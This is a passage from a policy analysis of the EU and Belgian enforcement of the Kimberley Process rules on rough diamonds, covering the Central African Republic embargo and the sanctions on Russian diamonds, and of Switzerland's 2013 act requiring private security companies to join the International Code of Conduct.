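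Belgium has eased the audit requirement for small dealers. FPS Economy normally requires an auditor's declaration every year, but dealers with less than €6.25 million in rough-diamond turnover need to provide one only every three years, unless the ministry asks for it sooner. The regulation allows this because it doesn't set a frequency for audits. But it requires dealers to keep invoices for only three years, so they may be about to discard the oldest ones when the audit takes place.

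Spot checks partly make up for this. According to the European Commission, officials select companies at random, look for the warranty on their invoices and check that they hold the right KP certificates. They also compare each company's annual declaration of its diamond stocks with the government's database of certificates. This is a better test than reading invoices alone, because it should reveal a dealer who has sold more diamonds than he could have bought legally.

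### Carriers and other service providers

Article 24 requires anyone whose services relate "directly or indirectly" to the rough-diamond trade to exercise due diligence to establish that the activities they serve comply with the regulation. The duty clearly covers carriers, and the word "indirectly" could extend it to banks and insurers. Article 24 also prohibits knowingly and intentionally taking part in schemes to get round the rules. A carrier that never questions its customers might therefore breach the due diligence duty even if it did not intend to help a smuggler.

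The regulation applies to EU citizens and companies as well as to conduct within EU territory. A Belgian dealer who organised a scheme from Dubai would therefore still be subject to the ban on circumvention.

A Belgian case from October 2005 suggests how much pressure governments can put on traders through a carrier. Authorities closed the shipping company Monstrey Worldwide after discovering that some clients had used it for Kimberley Process fraud and money laundering, according to Rapaport, a diamond-trade publication. By some counts, more than 300 companies had done business with the firm. Almost three years later, Antwerp traders were still complaining that police were raiding them and seizing their stock.

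### Penalties and enforcement in Belgium

Article 27 of the regulation leaves penalties to each member state, but requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and capable of preventing offenders from gaining any economic benefit. In principle this is more demanding than the American civil penalty, whose maximum could be far below the profit on a large parcel. However, the same offence may carry different penalties in Belgium and Portugal, and enforcement depends on the quality of 27 national laws.

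Belgium's controls are based on a law of 2 August 2002 that placed the diamond sector under government supervision. Before the EU adopted its regulation, the government's News.belgium service announced that a decree under this law would introduce registration for diamond dealers and powers to punish violations, partly to prepare for the EU rules. Only registered dealers may now import or export diamonds through Belgium. The ministry can refuse to register an applicant, who must then wait six months before reapplying. This lets officials keep a suspect applicant out of the trade without a conviction.

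Physical inspection has caught at least one shipment that a check of the papers might have missed. FPS Economy reported in a press release that it had detected a suspicious shipment at the Diamond Office while looking for stones that resembled those of the Central African Republic. Kimberley experts had compiled a description of that country's diamonds by colour, type and assortment, so inspectors did not have to rely on the certificate alone.

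The case of Omega Diamonds, an Antwerp dealer, involved much larger sums and ended much less satisfactorily. Between 2003 and 2008 the company imported €2.28 billion of diamonds from Congo and Angola, according to The Brussels Times' *Omega Diamonds*. The newspaper reported that the stones had passed through companies in Geneva and Dubai, where false invoices and certificates were made. David Renous, a former employee, prompted the investigation. Omega denied any fraud.

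In 2013 ten suspects agreed to pay €160 million to settle with the Antwerp prosecutor and the special tax inspectorate. Rapaport describes this as a settlement of unpaid taxes, so it was not a penalty for breaking the diamond regulation. John Crombez, the state secretary for tackling tax fraud, defended such deals as preferable to long trials, although he admitted he would rather see every accused company in court.

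In a separate case, the customs authorities alleged that Omega had given inaccurate information about the source and value of its diamonds when applying for import licences. The court in Antwerp acquitted the company and all the other defendants. According to Israel Diamond Exchange's *Omega Diamonds Fully Acquitted by Belgian Court*, which draws on a company statement, it did so because the Belgian legislation behind the case was incompatible with EU law. The court also ordered the finance ministry to pay the costs, and customs appealed.

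An acquittal on that ground does not establish whether the information was accurate. It also meant that some of the alleged fraud might go unpunished. The Brussels Times' *Omega Diamonds Fraud* reported that the settlement had not covered at least €205 million of transactions between Omega and fictitious companies in the United Arab Emirates.

Accounts differ on whether every shipment had KP certificates. Early in the investigation, JCK relayed a report in which court sources described finding a consignment without them. Omega later maintained that certificates had accompanied every shipment, that official experts had inspected the diamonds and their declared value, and that customs had never accused it of trading in "blood diamonds". If Omega was right about the certificates, the case shows that officials can learn little from them about a diamond's price or the companies that handled it.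 Belgium has since replaced the import licences with a declaration, which dealers have filed with each import since March 2022.

### How the Commission updates the regulation

A shipment can enter the EU only if it comes from a country listed in Annex II. Article 20 lets the Commission amend this list using information from the scheme's chair or other Participants, without a new law from the Council and the European Parliament. The regulation also does not require the Commission to consult the committee of member states that assists with delisting a trade association.

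The procedure is simple but can take months. Macao, for example, began applying the Kimberley scheme on 1 October 2019, and the European Commission (2020) adopted the regulation updating the list on 28 January 2020. For almost four months, Macao's certificates were therefore valid under the scheme but not sufficient for import into the EU.

By June 2025 the EU had amended the regulation 47 times, according to the Council of the European Union's consolidated text. The Commission adopted 43 of these amendments, 22 of them in the first four years. Of the other four, one revised several articles in February 2003, two adjusted EU laws for new member states and one added Greenland. The Commission can also update the list of national authorities and the design of the EU certificate, which must now be on paper that reacts to bleach and other solvents.

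Russia was still on the list in June 2025, so a Russian certificate continued to satisfy the diamond regulation. Separate EU sanctions have banned Russian non-industrial diamonds in stages since January 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

In 2021 the Commission proposed to replace the regulation with a single new text. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal was meant to make the law clearer, since the EU had already amended the regulation substantially and planned further changes. Parltrack's *Implementation of the Kimberley Process certification scheme*, a page that follows the bill through Parliament, shows that the trade committee reappointed Iuliu Winkler as the lead member for it in November 2024 and had still not reached a decision.

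## What the diamond laws achieved and what they could not reach

Legislators passed the diamond laws to cut off money for rebel armies, so one test of the laws is whether fighting fell in places where rebels could dig for diamonds. The best study suggests that it did, but it measures the effect of the Kimberley Process as a whole and cannot isolate what the laws added.

### Fighting and trade after 2002

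Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 km across. They used geological data to identify 689 squares where rivers could have carried diamonds away from their original rock. Rebels favoured these alluvial diamonds because people can dig them up with simple tools. The researchers relied on geology rather than the locations of working mines because war can open or close a mine. They recorded whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013, then compared the diamond squares with the rest.

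Before the scheme, about 8.6% of diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of other squares. From 2002 to 2005, the share in diamond squares fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the others, which is more than half of the earlier rate. The estimated effect grew to between 6.5 and 7.2 points in later years, partly because fighting increased elsewhere.

The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, partly for reasons unrelated to diamonds. Angolan troops, for example, killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi that February. When the researchers left out both countries, the effect for 2002–2005 fell by about half and the statistical evidence for it became weak. The evidence for later years held up better, with reductions of 4.0 points in 2006–2009 and 4.5 points in 2010–2013.

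Other checks supported the result. Comparing squares within the same country and year gave a reduction of 4.5 points for 2002–2005, and using a second conflict database gave 5.1. Squares suitable for alluvial gold showed no similar change, so the cause was probably specific to diamonds.

It is less clear that legal force was the cause. The researchers date the scheme's effect from 2002, when negotiators asked governments that could already issue certificates to start doing so, but the EU and American import bans took effect only in 2003. Traders may have changed their behaviour because they expected the laws, but the study cannot show this. It also cannot compare countries that made the scheme compulsory with countries that left it voluntary, because almost every serious participant passed a law.

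Evidence on trade is closer to what the laws directly control. Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that two countries traded more rough diamonds when both belonged to the scheme. They also found that internal armed conflict reduced a country's exports more under the scheme, which is the effect the import bans should have. But trade statistics do not record smuggled stones, so a fall in recorded exports could mean either that rebels lost their buyers or that they found new ones.

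### Where the 15% and 99.8% figures come from

Supporters of the Kimberley Process often say that conflict diamonds fell from 15% of world trade to less than 1%. The Mail & Guardian reported on an industry-funded study that credited the process with helping to reduce the share from 15%. In 2006, Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group that had investigated Sierra Leone's diamonds, traced the numbers behind such claims. IDEX Online's *PAC Estimates Conflict Diamonds at 0.1%-0.2% of Trade* (2006) reproduces its calculations.

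| Period | Estimated value of conflict diamonds per year | Share of world rough diamonds by value |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1997 | $400–800 million, mostly from Angola's UNITA rebels | 7–14% |
| 1999 | $255 million from Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 3.7% |
| About 2006 | $9–23 million, all from Côte d'Ivoire | 0.1–0.2% |

On these figures, about half or more of the decline had happened by 1999, before the Kimberley negotiations began, as UNITA lost control of mining areas. Comparing 15% with today's share therefore credits the scheme with a decline that began before it. The 1999 figure, usually rounded to 4%, is the fairer starting point, but the decline since then overlaps with the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone.

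The 15% figure is also uncertain. It depends on a UN estimate that UNITA exported as much as $700 million of diamonds a year, and the campaign group acknowledged that the true amount could be half that. Sources also disagree on the date, with the industry-funded study applying 15% to the mid-1990s and Smillie applying it to the late 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict* gave a range of 3.7% to 15% for 2000.

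The Kimberley Process has stated on its website that 99.8% of the world's diamonds come from conflict-free sources, which is consistent with the campaign group's upper estimate of 0.2% for conflict diamonds. However, Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict-free* cites the scheme's own profile for 99.8% as its members' share of world diamond production. That share is not evidence of who profits from the stones.

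Rebels probably earn much less from diamonds than they did in the 1990s. Global Witness' *The Truth About Diamonds* says smuggling makes conflict diamonds' share of global trade extremely difficult to estimate, but puts illicit diamonds of all kinds at up to 20%.

### The Central African Republic embargo

The laws faced a harder test in the Central African Republic, where armed groups were still profiting from diamonds. In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka seized the capital, Bangui, and the KP suspended the country that May. Its exporters could then no longer supply the valid Participant's certificate that American and EU laws require for imports.

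*A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024) reports that legal exports fell from 365,917 carats in 2012 to 10,653 in 2016. By then the KP had begun to readmit diamonds from eight south-western districts that it judged under government control and free of rebel interference. Exports recovered to 118,044 carats in 2022, about a third of the pre-embargo level.

Many diamonds left the country anyway. A civil society expert told Beevor that smugglers had taken only 10–20% of the country's diamonds before 2013. Diamonds smuggled from 2016 to 2020 were worth an estimated $183 million to $240 million. By the end of 2024, sources for a United Nations (2025) panel of experts, including government officials, thought that as much as 90% of the country's gold and diamonds might be leaving illegally. These figures are informed guesses, and the last one covers gold as well as diamonds, but together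 they suggest that the illegal trade grew.

Smugglers could take stones across the border to Cameroon and on to a trading centre such as Dubai. A dealer there could add them to a parcel of mixed origin. The next buyer would see only the new certificate and could not tell that some stones had never had one. Polishing the smuggled stones was even simpler, since it took them outside the scheme.

Belgian authorities caught one such consignment in Antwerp. The stones had come through Dubai with a KP certificate that listed their origin as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Investigators believed that associates of Badica, a Central African diamond buyer, had bought them in areas under rebel control. In August 2015 the UN imposed sanctions on Badica and its Antwerp sister company, Kardiam. A former member of the UN panel told Beevor that other companies were also buying from rebels and that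 Badica was just the biggest. It was also the only company the panel had enough evidence against.

The embargo seriously damaged legitimate mining. Diggers may work for weeks without finding a diamond, so they depend on buyers who pay for their food and equipment in advance. Violence had already driven many of these buyers out of the country, and the fall in legal demand left the rest with less money to invest. Smugglers offered better prices, partly because they had not funded the digging.

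Even in the districts that reopened, parcels could wait in Bangui for one to three months while the KP's monitoring team checked them. This gave traders who needed cash a reason to sell only some of their diamonds legally. In 2019 the KP let exporters ship first and send photographs for checking afterwards. An expert who had worked on the monitoring team told Beevor that the photographs were often poor and arrived months late, after the stones had disappeared into the market.

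Many miners turned to gold, which the embargo did not cover and which they could sell locally. Rising gold prices also encouraged the shift. Another former UN panel member thought conflict financing had probably not fallen overall, but just moved from diamonds to gold. If so, the diamond laws could have worked exactly as written without reducing the money available for war.

The KP lifted the embargo at its plenary in Dubai on 12–15 November 2024. The security case for doing so was that the army, Russian Wagner mercenaries and Rwandan troops had retaken most major towns since 2021. A KP mission also visited diamond areas in September 2024. However, armed groups still dominated the north-east and profited from diamonds there, according to *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, an analysis by IPIS, a Belgian research institute in the KP's Civil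 Society Coalition.

IPIS attributes the decision to lift the embargo on diamonds from the Central African Republic mainly to politics. Russia had put the issue on the agenda when it chaired the Kimberley Process (KP) in 2020–2021, and the United Arab Emirates pressed much harder as chair in 2024. Participants reopened the whole trade at once and required only progress reports the following year. *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, a later IPIS report based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, concluded that the embargo had often harmed miners more than armed groups. It also criticised the KP for lifting the embargo without a clear plan to deal with smuggling and insecurity.

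An early test went badly when a 177-carat diamond, one of the largest ever found in the country, disappeared in January 2025. The authorities had unveiled it weeks after the embargo ended. Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan (2025) report in *Captured Riches* that a licensed South African trader's $5 million deal for the stone collapsed after Wagner's local leader intervened. Their sources confirmed there was no record of a legal export.

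### A definition that covers only rebels

The KP defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments, but it does not define a legitimate government. This caused trouble within months of the scheme's launch, when François Bozizé's rebels, who had exploited diamonds, captured Bangui in 2003 and made him president. The KP suspended the Central African Republic for two months, then readmitted it that June. Bozizé no longer led a rebel movement, so his forces' diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds.

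National laws share this limit because they rely on certificates, which an abusive government can still issue. Customs officers have no reason to refuse that government's diamonds unless the other Participants suspend it or a separate law bars them.

The scheme did not cover serious violence in Zimbabwe's diamond fields. In November 2008 the army seized the Marange fields in an operation that killed at least 107 people, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited by Beevor. Soldiers later forced people, including children, to mine, while Marange diamonds left the country with lawful certificates. Human Rights Watch called for Zimbabwe's suspension but acknowledged that human rights were only implicit in the scheme's text.

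Zimbabwe agreed to a reform plan in late 2009 and avoided suspension, although the army kept control of the diamond fields. In November 2011 the Kimberley Process accepted a new deal that allowed exports to continue. Global Witness, the campaign group that had first exposed Angola's conflict diamonds, left the scheme in protest the next month.

Widening the definition requires consensus, so a single Participant can block it. The same requirement can also protect restrictions, and it helped to stop an earlier proposal to open more Central African districts to exports. In both cases it favours existing rules, and the definition is still essentially the one from 2003. Participants failed to agree on a new one at New Delhi in 2019, after a three-year review. In 2022 the president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, told delegates in Gaborone that failure was "not an option",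 according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

The African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording for the definition of conflict diamonds in May 2025. *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025), an article on Mining.com, describes the text that went to the Dubai plenary that November. That text would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It would also have covered systematic or widespread violence, whether or not anyone was trying to overthrow a government.

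The proposal would have been a substantial expansion but still left out government forces. Western countries wanted to include them, but many African producers argued that this would politicise the scheme and undermine state sovereignty. The plenary ended in deadlock after five days. The World Diamond Council blamed a small group of Participants for pushing the KP into matters of national security, while the Civil Society Coalition said vetoes had come from all sides.

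The next attempt, in New Delhi, also ended without agreement. The council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, opened the plenary on 30 November 2026 by asking for an immediate decision, but on 4 December he reported that the definition was still unsettled. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* does not identify who blocked agreement. Delegates did agree on four administrative matters, including a budget for the secretariat, according to Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). VanderLinden plans to ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the definition again.

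### The ban on Russian diamonds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the gap matter much more to Western governments. Russia is one of the world's largest diamond producers, and the state is a major shareholder in Alrosa, its main diamond mining company. Revenue that a government spends on invading another country does not count as rebel financing, so Russian diamonds kept their KP certificates. At a KP meeting in Botswana in June 2022, Russia and several allies blocked a proposal to discuss the war. In December 2026 the Civil Society Coalition was still complaining that Participants could not agree even to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds.

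The G7 countries and the EU turned to sanctions law, which did not require Russia's consent. The United States banned direct imports of Russian non-industrial diamonds in March 2022, but this left a large gap because a Russian stone cut in India could enter as an Indian product. In December 2023 the G7 agreed on wider restrictions. The EU adopted its version on 18 December and introduced it in stages:

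- from 1 January 2024, the EU banned non-industrial diamonds coming directly from Russia;
- from 1 March 2024, it also banned Russian diamonds of at least one carat that had been polished in another country; and
- from 1 September 2024, it lowered the threshold to half a carat and extended the restrictions to laboratory-grown diamonds and to jewellery and watches containing diamonds.

To enforce these bans, officials need to know where a diamond was mined. A KP certificate can help prove this for a parcel from one country, but for a mixed parcel the importer needs other evidence, such as invoices that trace the stones back to their source. For polished diamonds, the records have to trace the stones back through the cutting factory.

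The EU used the Diamond Office in Antwerp to check the origin of rough stones, while the United States let importers certify origin themselves. The EU planned a compulsory electronic tracing system for September 2024 but postponed it.

False origins remain a risk. IPIS suggests that Russia could send diamonds to the Central African Republic and export them as local stones, with genuine certificates. A sudden jump in exports would normally arouse suspicion, but officials would expect one after an embargo ends. But IPIS also credits the sanctions with significant advances in tracing diamonds, which could help expose this kind of fraud.

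### The case for keeping the scheme

The strongest argument for the KP is that almost the whole diamond trade belongs to it. It had 60 Participants representing 86 countries in December 2026, so a suspended country loses nearly all its lawful customers. Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme when it lifted the Central African embargo, considers it arguably the most successful attempt to govern an entire commodity's supply chain. His *Indispensable integrity* argues that other industries should copy the scheme's state-backed structure.

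Certification also protects producers with no connection to a war. VanderLinden named Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Angola as countries where diamonds can help pay for schools, healthcare and infrastructure. Binzel and colleagues note that official exports from producing countries rose significantly under the scheme, which gives governments more trade to tax. Smillie recalls that the campaigners who accepted a weak agreement in 2002 knew a consumer campaign against diamonds would hurt hundreds of thousands of innocent miners and polishers in poor countries.

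These benefits come mainly from keeping lawful trade open, and a government can enjoy them while its own forces commit abuses. Near-universal membership also makes consensus harder to reach. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance* warns against copying the model for other minerals, arguing that the model does more to hide problems than to solve them. IPIS also expects that the Central African embargo was the KP's last. If so, the national laws will still keep out diamonds without certificates, but Participants will no longer use them to isolate a country at war.

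Partnership Africa Canada, now called IMPACT, has reached a similar view of the scheme it helped create. It argues that other industries have moved towards due diligence, which makes companies responsible for investigating their own suppliers instead of relying on government certificates.

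## Switzerland's 2013 act on private security companies

Switzerland's parliament passed the act on private security companies on 27 September 2013, and it took effect on 1 September 2015. A company that provides security services abroad from Switzerland must join the International Code of Conduct, which the Swiss government helped launch. The company must also declare its planned work to the foreign ministry (FDFA) and wait for an answer before starting.

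### Why Switzerland legislated

In May 2008 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, declined for the time being to regulate security companies that worked in conflict zones. *Erläuternder Bericht zum Entwurf des Bundesgesetzes* (Füzesséry, 2011), the justice ministry's commentary on the first draft of the act, gives the reasons. Few such companies seemed drawn to Switzerland, and controlling them properly would have taken too much effort for such a marginal industry. The council also wanted to see how international law and other countries' laws developed.

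Switzerland reconsidered regulating private security companies after Aegis, a British one, set up a holding company in Basel. Aegis Group Holdings AG entered the city's commercial register on 24 March 2010, according to IPS's *Switzerland Checks Mercenaries, Partially* (2013). By August it had taken over the London-based Aegis Defence Services, which worked in Iraq and Afghanistan and said it had 1,500 workers. Aegis's representatives described the Basel office as purely administrative, but the move provoked fierce reactions in the media. On 25 August 2010 the Federal Council told the justice ministry to examine whether Switzerland needed a law after all.

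Aegis triggered the act, but there were other reasons for it. A member of parliament had raised the subject in 2004, and by the end of 2010 officials had counted about twenty companies in eight cantons that worked in conflict zones or might do so. The cantons regulated security firms at home, but no authority supervised their work abroad. Aegis's registration in Basel suggested that a large foreign company might want a Swiss address for the country's reputation, neutrality and financial centre. It also showed that a law covering only companies that employed guards would miss a holding company that owned such a company.

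Both chambers of parliament had passed a motion calling for a licensing system. The Federal Council chose a lighter system, partly because licensing would have required officials to check each company's reputation and inspect its work in war zones. Foreign governments might also have mistaken a Swiss licence for a guarantee of good conduct, which could have attracted more companies. The Swiss Federal Council's *Banning private military companies in Switzerland* (2013) announced the alternative, under which companies report their plans in advance and officials step in only where they see a problem. Compulsory membership of the Code fits this approach because it leaves part of the vetting to others.

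Aegis left before the act took effect. Its shareholders decided in April 2014 to move the holding company out of Basel, and a spokeswoman called the decision "a direct consequence" of the law, according to Swissinfo's *Mercenary firm pulls out of Basel over new law*. Aegis's main clients were the American and British governments, and the company considered the act's disclosure requirements incompatible with the secrecy they required.

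### The duty to join

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) applies to companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland, recruit or train people in Switzerland for such work, or control another company that does either. Individuals who do these things have the same duties as companies.

The act covers bodyguarding and the guarding of property only in a "complex environment", where unrest, disaster or war has undermined the rule of law and the state can barely cope. In most places abroad, it also covers other services, including searching people, running prisons, maintaining weapons systems, training or supporting foreign armed forces, and intelligence work. The act exempts only bodyguarding, property guarding and event security in the EU and the other European Free Trade Association countries.

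A company in Zurich that wants to protect aid workers in a country at war must sign up to the Code "in the version dated 9 November 2010" (Article 7). Under Article 2 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), it does this by joining the Code Association (ICoCA).

The company then declares the job to the ministry. Article 10 requires it to describe the work, the client, the staff and their training, and to attach proof that it has acceded to the Code. According to the FDFA's *Guidelines to the Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad*, the ministry does not treat a declaration as received until it is complete, so the review period cannot begin without proof of accession.

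Once the file is complete, the ministry has 14 days to tell the company whether it will open a review. A review should take 30 days, although officials can extend it, and the company must normally wait until it ends. Declarations are free, but the ministry charges the company between 150 and 350 francs for each hour officials spend on a review.

The provisions described so far only require the company to join the scheme. Article 14(2) enforces the Code's contents by requiring the ministry to prohibit all or part of an activity by a company that "does not comply with the provisions of the Code of Conduct". A company whose guards break the Code's rules on firearms could therefore lose the right to continue the contract. The ministry's only discretion is over how much of the activity to prohibit.

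The duty extends to subcontractors. Article 6 requires the Zurich company to ensure that any firm it hires for the work observes the same constraints, and the guidelines require that firm to join the Code too, even if it is abroad and the act would not otherwise apply to it. This goes further than the Code, which requires a member to make its subcontractors follow the principles but not to make them join.

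A company that cannot join the Association through no fault of its own can ask the Association to confirm this and submit the confirmation in place of proof of membership. A parent company can do this only if the subsidiary that does the work has joined. The Association therefore decides both who can join and who qualifies for the main exemption, so a Swiss company that disagrees with its decision has to persuade a private body before it can satisfy the ministry.

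Under Article 9 of the ordinance, a company that withdraws from the Association or is expelled must tell the ministry at once and explain why. If the reasons don't rule out a return, the ministry gives the company six months to rejoin. If it doesn't rejoin in that time, the ministry must prohibit some or all of its activities. Article 9 does not require the company to stop work during those six months, but the ministry could stop it under Article 14 if the company was expelled for breaking the Code.

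### Which version of the Code applies

Article 7 refers to a fixed version of the Code. The foreign ministry may decide that a later amendment also applies under the act, as long as the amendment does not contradict the act. Revisions therefore need the ministry's approval but not a vote in Parliament.

It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the amendments of December 2021. Its September 2025 guidelines explain the duty to join the Association but don't mention adopting the amendments, and they date the Code to 2010. If the ministry has not adopted them, a Swiss company must follow both the current version of the Code, as a member of the Association, and the 2010 version, under Swiss law.

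This would make little practical difference for most of the rules of conduct. It matters more for the definition of security services, which the Association widened considerably in 2021.

### The act's own prohibitions and penalties

A company that joins the Code must still comply with the rest of the act. Article 8 prohibits recruiting, training or supplying people in Switzerland to take a direct part in hostilities abroad, and prohibits running or controlling a company that does so. People who live in Switzerland and work for a company covered by the act may not take a direct part in such hostilities either. Article 9 prohibits services if it "may be assumed" that the client will use them in connection with serious human rights violations. The ministry does not have to prove that the company intended this. The guidelines require only that a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

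The difference between direct and indirect participation in hostilities can be small. A guard who protects a military depot against thieves is not taking part in hostilities, but one who defends it against enemy soldiers is. An unarmed contractor who marks targets for air strikes is also taking part. Maintaining an army's weapons or training its soldiers is usually indirect participation, so the act does not ban it outright.

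Josef Lang, a critic of the bill, objected to this gap. *Switzerland checks mercenaries partially*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces his argument that companies could still work in foreign wars and take part in them indirectly. Article 14(1) of the act requires the ministry to prohibit any activity that conflicts with Swiss security, neutrality, foreign policy or international law, and to look especially closely at support for foreign forces. This covers much of what worried Lang, but it relies on an official's judgement rather than a clear ban.

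Where there is a manifest national interest, Article 15 lets the Federal Council authorise work that the ministry would otherwise have to stop under Article 14, but not anything that Articles 8 and 9 prohibit. As worded, Article 14 covers work by a company in breach of the Code, so the Council could authorise that too.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Article 21: taking a direct part in hostilities, or breaching the prohibitions in Articles 8 and 9 | Three years in prison or a monetary penalty |
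| Article 22: ignoring the ministry's prohibition of an activity | One year in prison or a monetary penalty |
| Article 23: failing to declare work, or starting it too early | One year in prison or a fine; a financial penalty only for negligence |
| Article 24: withholding information, refusing access or making false statements | Fine of 100,000 francs, or 40,000 for negligence |

The ministry can also order the liquidation of a company that defies a prohibition, and can confiscate any surplus.

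None of these articles makes it an offence to stay out of the Code or to break its rules. A company that never joins commits an offence only if it works without a valid declaration. A company that joins and then breaks the Code can be prosecuted under Article 22 only if the ministry finds out and issues a prohibition, and the company ignores it. Prosecutors can act sooner if the conduct is also an ordinary crime or falls under Article 8 or 9.

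### Ten years of declarations

In 2025, 21 companies made 82 declarations, according to the FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026). The ministry opened one review, which was still running at the end of the year, and prohibited no activities. Companies also asked about 68 other activities that did not need a declaration.

The system used to be much busier. The FDFA's *2017 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2018) records 459 declarations from 24 companies. The ministry opened 18 reviews that year. It let 13 projects go ahead and prohibited two, and companies withdrew the other three. Both prohibitions concerned logistical support for armed or security forces in the Middle East. In one case officials feared the customer would use the support to violate human rights, and in the other they worried about regional stability.

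| Year | Declarations | Reviews opened | Activities prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 459 | 18 | 2 |
| 2021 | 157 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 95 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the fall in declarations resulted from a revised ordinance that, since January 2021, has defined military support more narrowly and exempted many services that go with an arms export. FDFA's *Private security services provided abroad in 2021* (2022) attributes a significant drop in declarable activities to these changes. The ministry also blamed the pandemic for a slowdown in business that year. Declarations totalled 95 in both 2022 and 2023, according to FDFA's *Private security services provided abroad in 2022* (2023) and save.ch's *Private security services abroad*. In 2025 the ministry narrowed its definition of intelligence work to exclude research from public sources, which reduced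 the number again.

The number of declarations is a poor measure of how much work companies do. Many declarations in 2017 were for small, repetitive guarding jobs. The guidelines now let a company cover standard services with a single framework declaration, normally valid for six months. The number of companies making declarations hardly changed, from 24 in 2017 to 21 in 2025.

The ministry opened 26 reviews in 2019, the most in any year, but only three in 2020. This fall came before the ordinance, so the ordinance cannot have caused it. The pandemic may have reduced the number of risky projects. Officials may also have become more cautious after their most prominent prohibition, in June 2019, met strong resistance.

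Prosecutions have been rare. In 2025 the Attorney General's office penalised one person for negligently failing to declare an activity and dropped part of the same case against two others. The case followed a complaint the ministry filed in 2023. The ministry filed two more complaints in 2025, both for suspected failures to declare, one of which also alleged direct participation in hostilities.

### The Pilatus case

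The 2019 prohibition concerned Pilatus, a Swiss aircraft manufacturer. In 2017 it had agreed to spend five years maintaining 55 PC-21 military training aircraft for the Saudi air force, according to Swissinfo's *Aircraft company banned from providing services to Saudi Arabia*.

The Swiss foreign ministry examined Pilatus's services in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Jordan. These included technical support, managing spare parts and fixing faults. On 26 June 2019, the ministry announced that it had banned the services in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates and reported Pilatus to the Attorney General (FDFA, 2019). Officials classed the work as logistical support for armed forces and said Pilatus had failed to meet its legal obligations.

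Pilatus had 90 days to stop. According to Swissinfo's *Pilatus challenges ‘export ban’ to Saudi Arabia and UAE*, the company called the ban incomprehensible and disproportionate, and argued that it amounted to a future export ban. Customers are unlikely to buy aircraft from a manufacturer that may not be allowed to repair them. The FDFA said that the decision was legal, not political, and that Pilatus could appeal.

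Pilatus appealed to the Federal Administrative Court in St Gallen. The court first suspended the ban, so the company did not have to recall its staff while the case continued. It later annulled the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE*.

The case also exposed disagreement within the government over how to interpret the act. Because of this disagreement, a member of parliament, Schilliger, asked in September 2019 for a report on how to give exporters more legal certainty. The lower house adopted his request that December, according to the Swiss Federal Council's reply.

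The revised ordinance gave exporters much of what they wanted. Under Article 8a, a company that exports war materiel or other controlled goods does not have to declare later repairs closely connected with them, as long as officials would still permit the export. This exemption probably covers much of the work that the ministry had tried to ban. Companies must still declare operational support for armed forces.

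The foreign ministry also lost some of its independence. Under Article 8b, it must now normally consult the intelligence service and then agree on any prohibition with the economic affairs secretariat and the defence ministry. If they cannot agree, or if the matter is important to foreign or security policy, the Federal Council decides. A case like that of Pilatus would therefore go to the Federal Council today. The guidelines give the "political reach" of such decisions as the reason.

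Pilatus was arguing about military support under the act itself, and the Code played no visible part. This is not very surprising, since the Code was not written with aircraft mechanics in mind.

### Arms makers and detectives in a scheme for guards

The 2010 Code defined security services as guarding people and property, and any other activity that requires staff to carry or operate a weapon. The Swiss act covers many more services, and it requires every company within its scope to join the Code. A company may therefore have to join a code written mainly for armed guards because its engineers repair a radar system or its detectives investigate a bank's business partner.

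Guarding companies still filed most of the declarations in 2017, when bodyguarding and property protection accounted for 279 of the 457 declared services (61%). Investigation agencies, mostly in the financial sector, filed most of the 109 declarations of intelligence work. Another 50 declarations concerned support for armed forces, generally by industrial companies.

By 2025, guarding had fallen to about a tenth of the services that companies declared, with eight cases of bodyguarding and none of property guarding. The other declarations came mainly from arms and technology manufacturers, investigation agencies and one large company in international aviation that carries out searches and checks. So the membership duty now applies mostly to businesses the Code was not written for, and lawmakers could easily repeat this mistake with a similar duty for AI companies.

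Membership still matters for these companies. Under ICoCA's current text, members must also refuse bribes, vet their staff, report suspected serious crimes, run a complaints procedure and respect people's privacy. The privacy requirement is relevant to a detective agency. But many of the most specific rules deal with firearms, detention and the use of force, and a company that only services equipment could comply with them without changing anything.

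The 2021 amendments to the Association's Code brought its list of security services closer to the Swiss act's. The list now includes support and training for armed forces and the operation and maintenance of weapons systems. Parts of it, such as the passages on prisons and searches, match Article 4 of the act almost word for word, so the drafters probably borrowed from it. Private detective work for commercial clients is still not clearly on the list.

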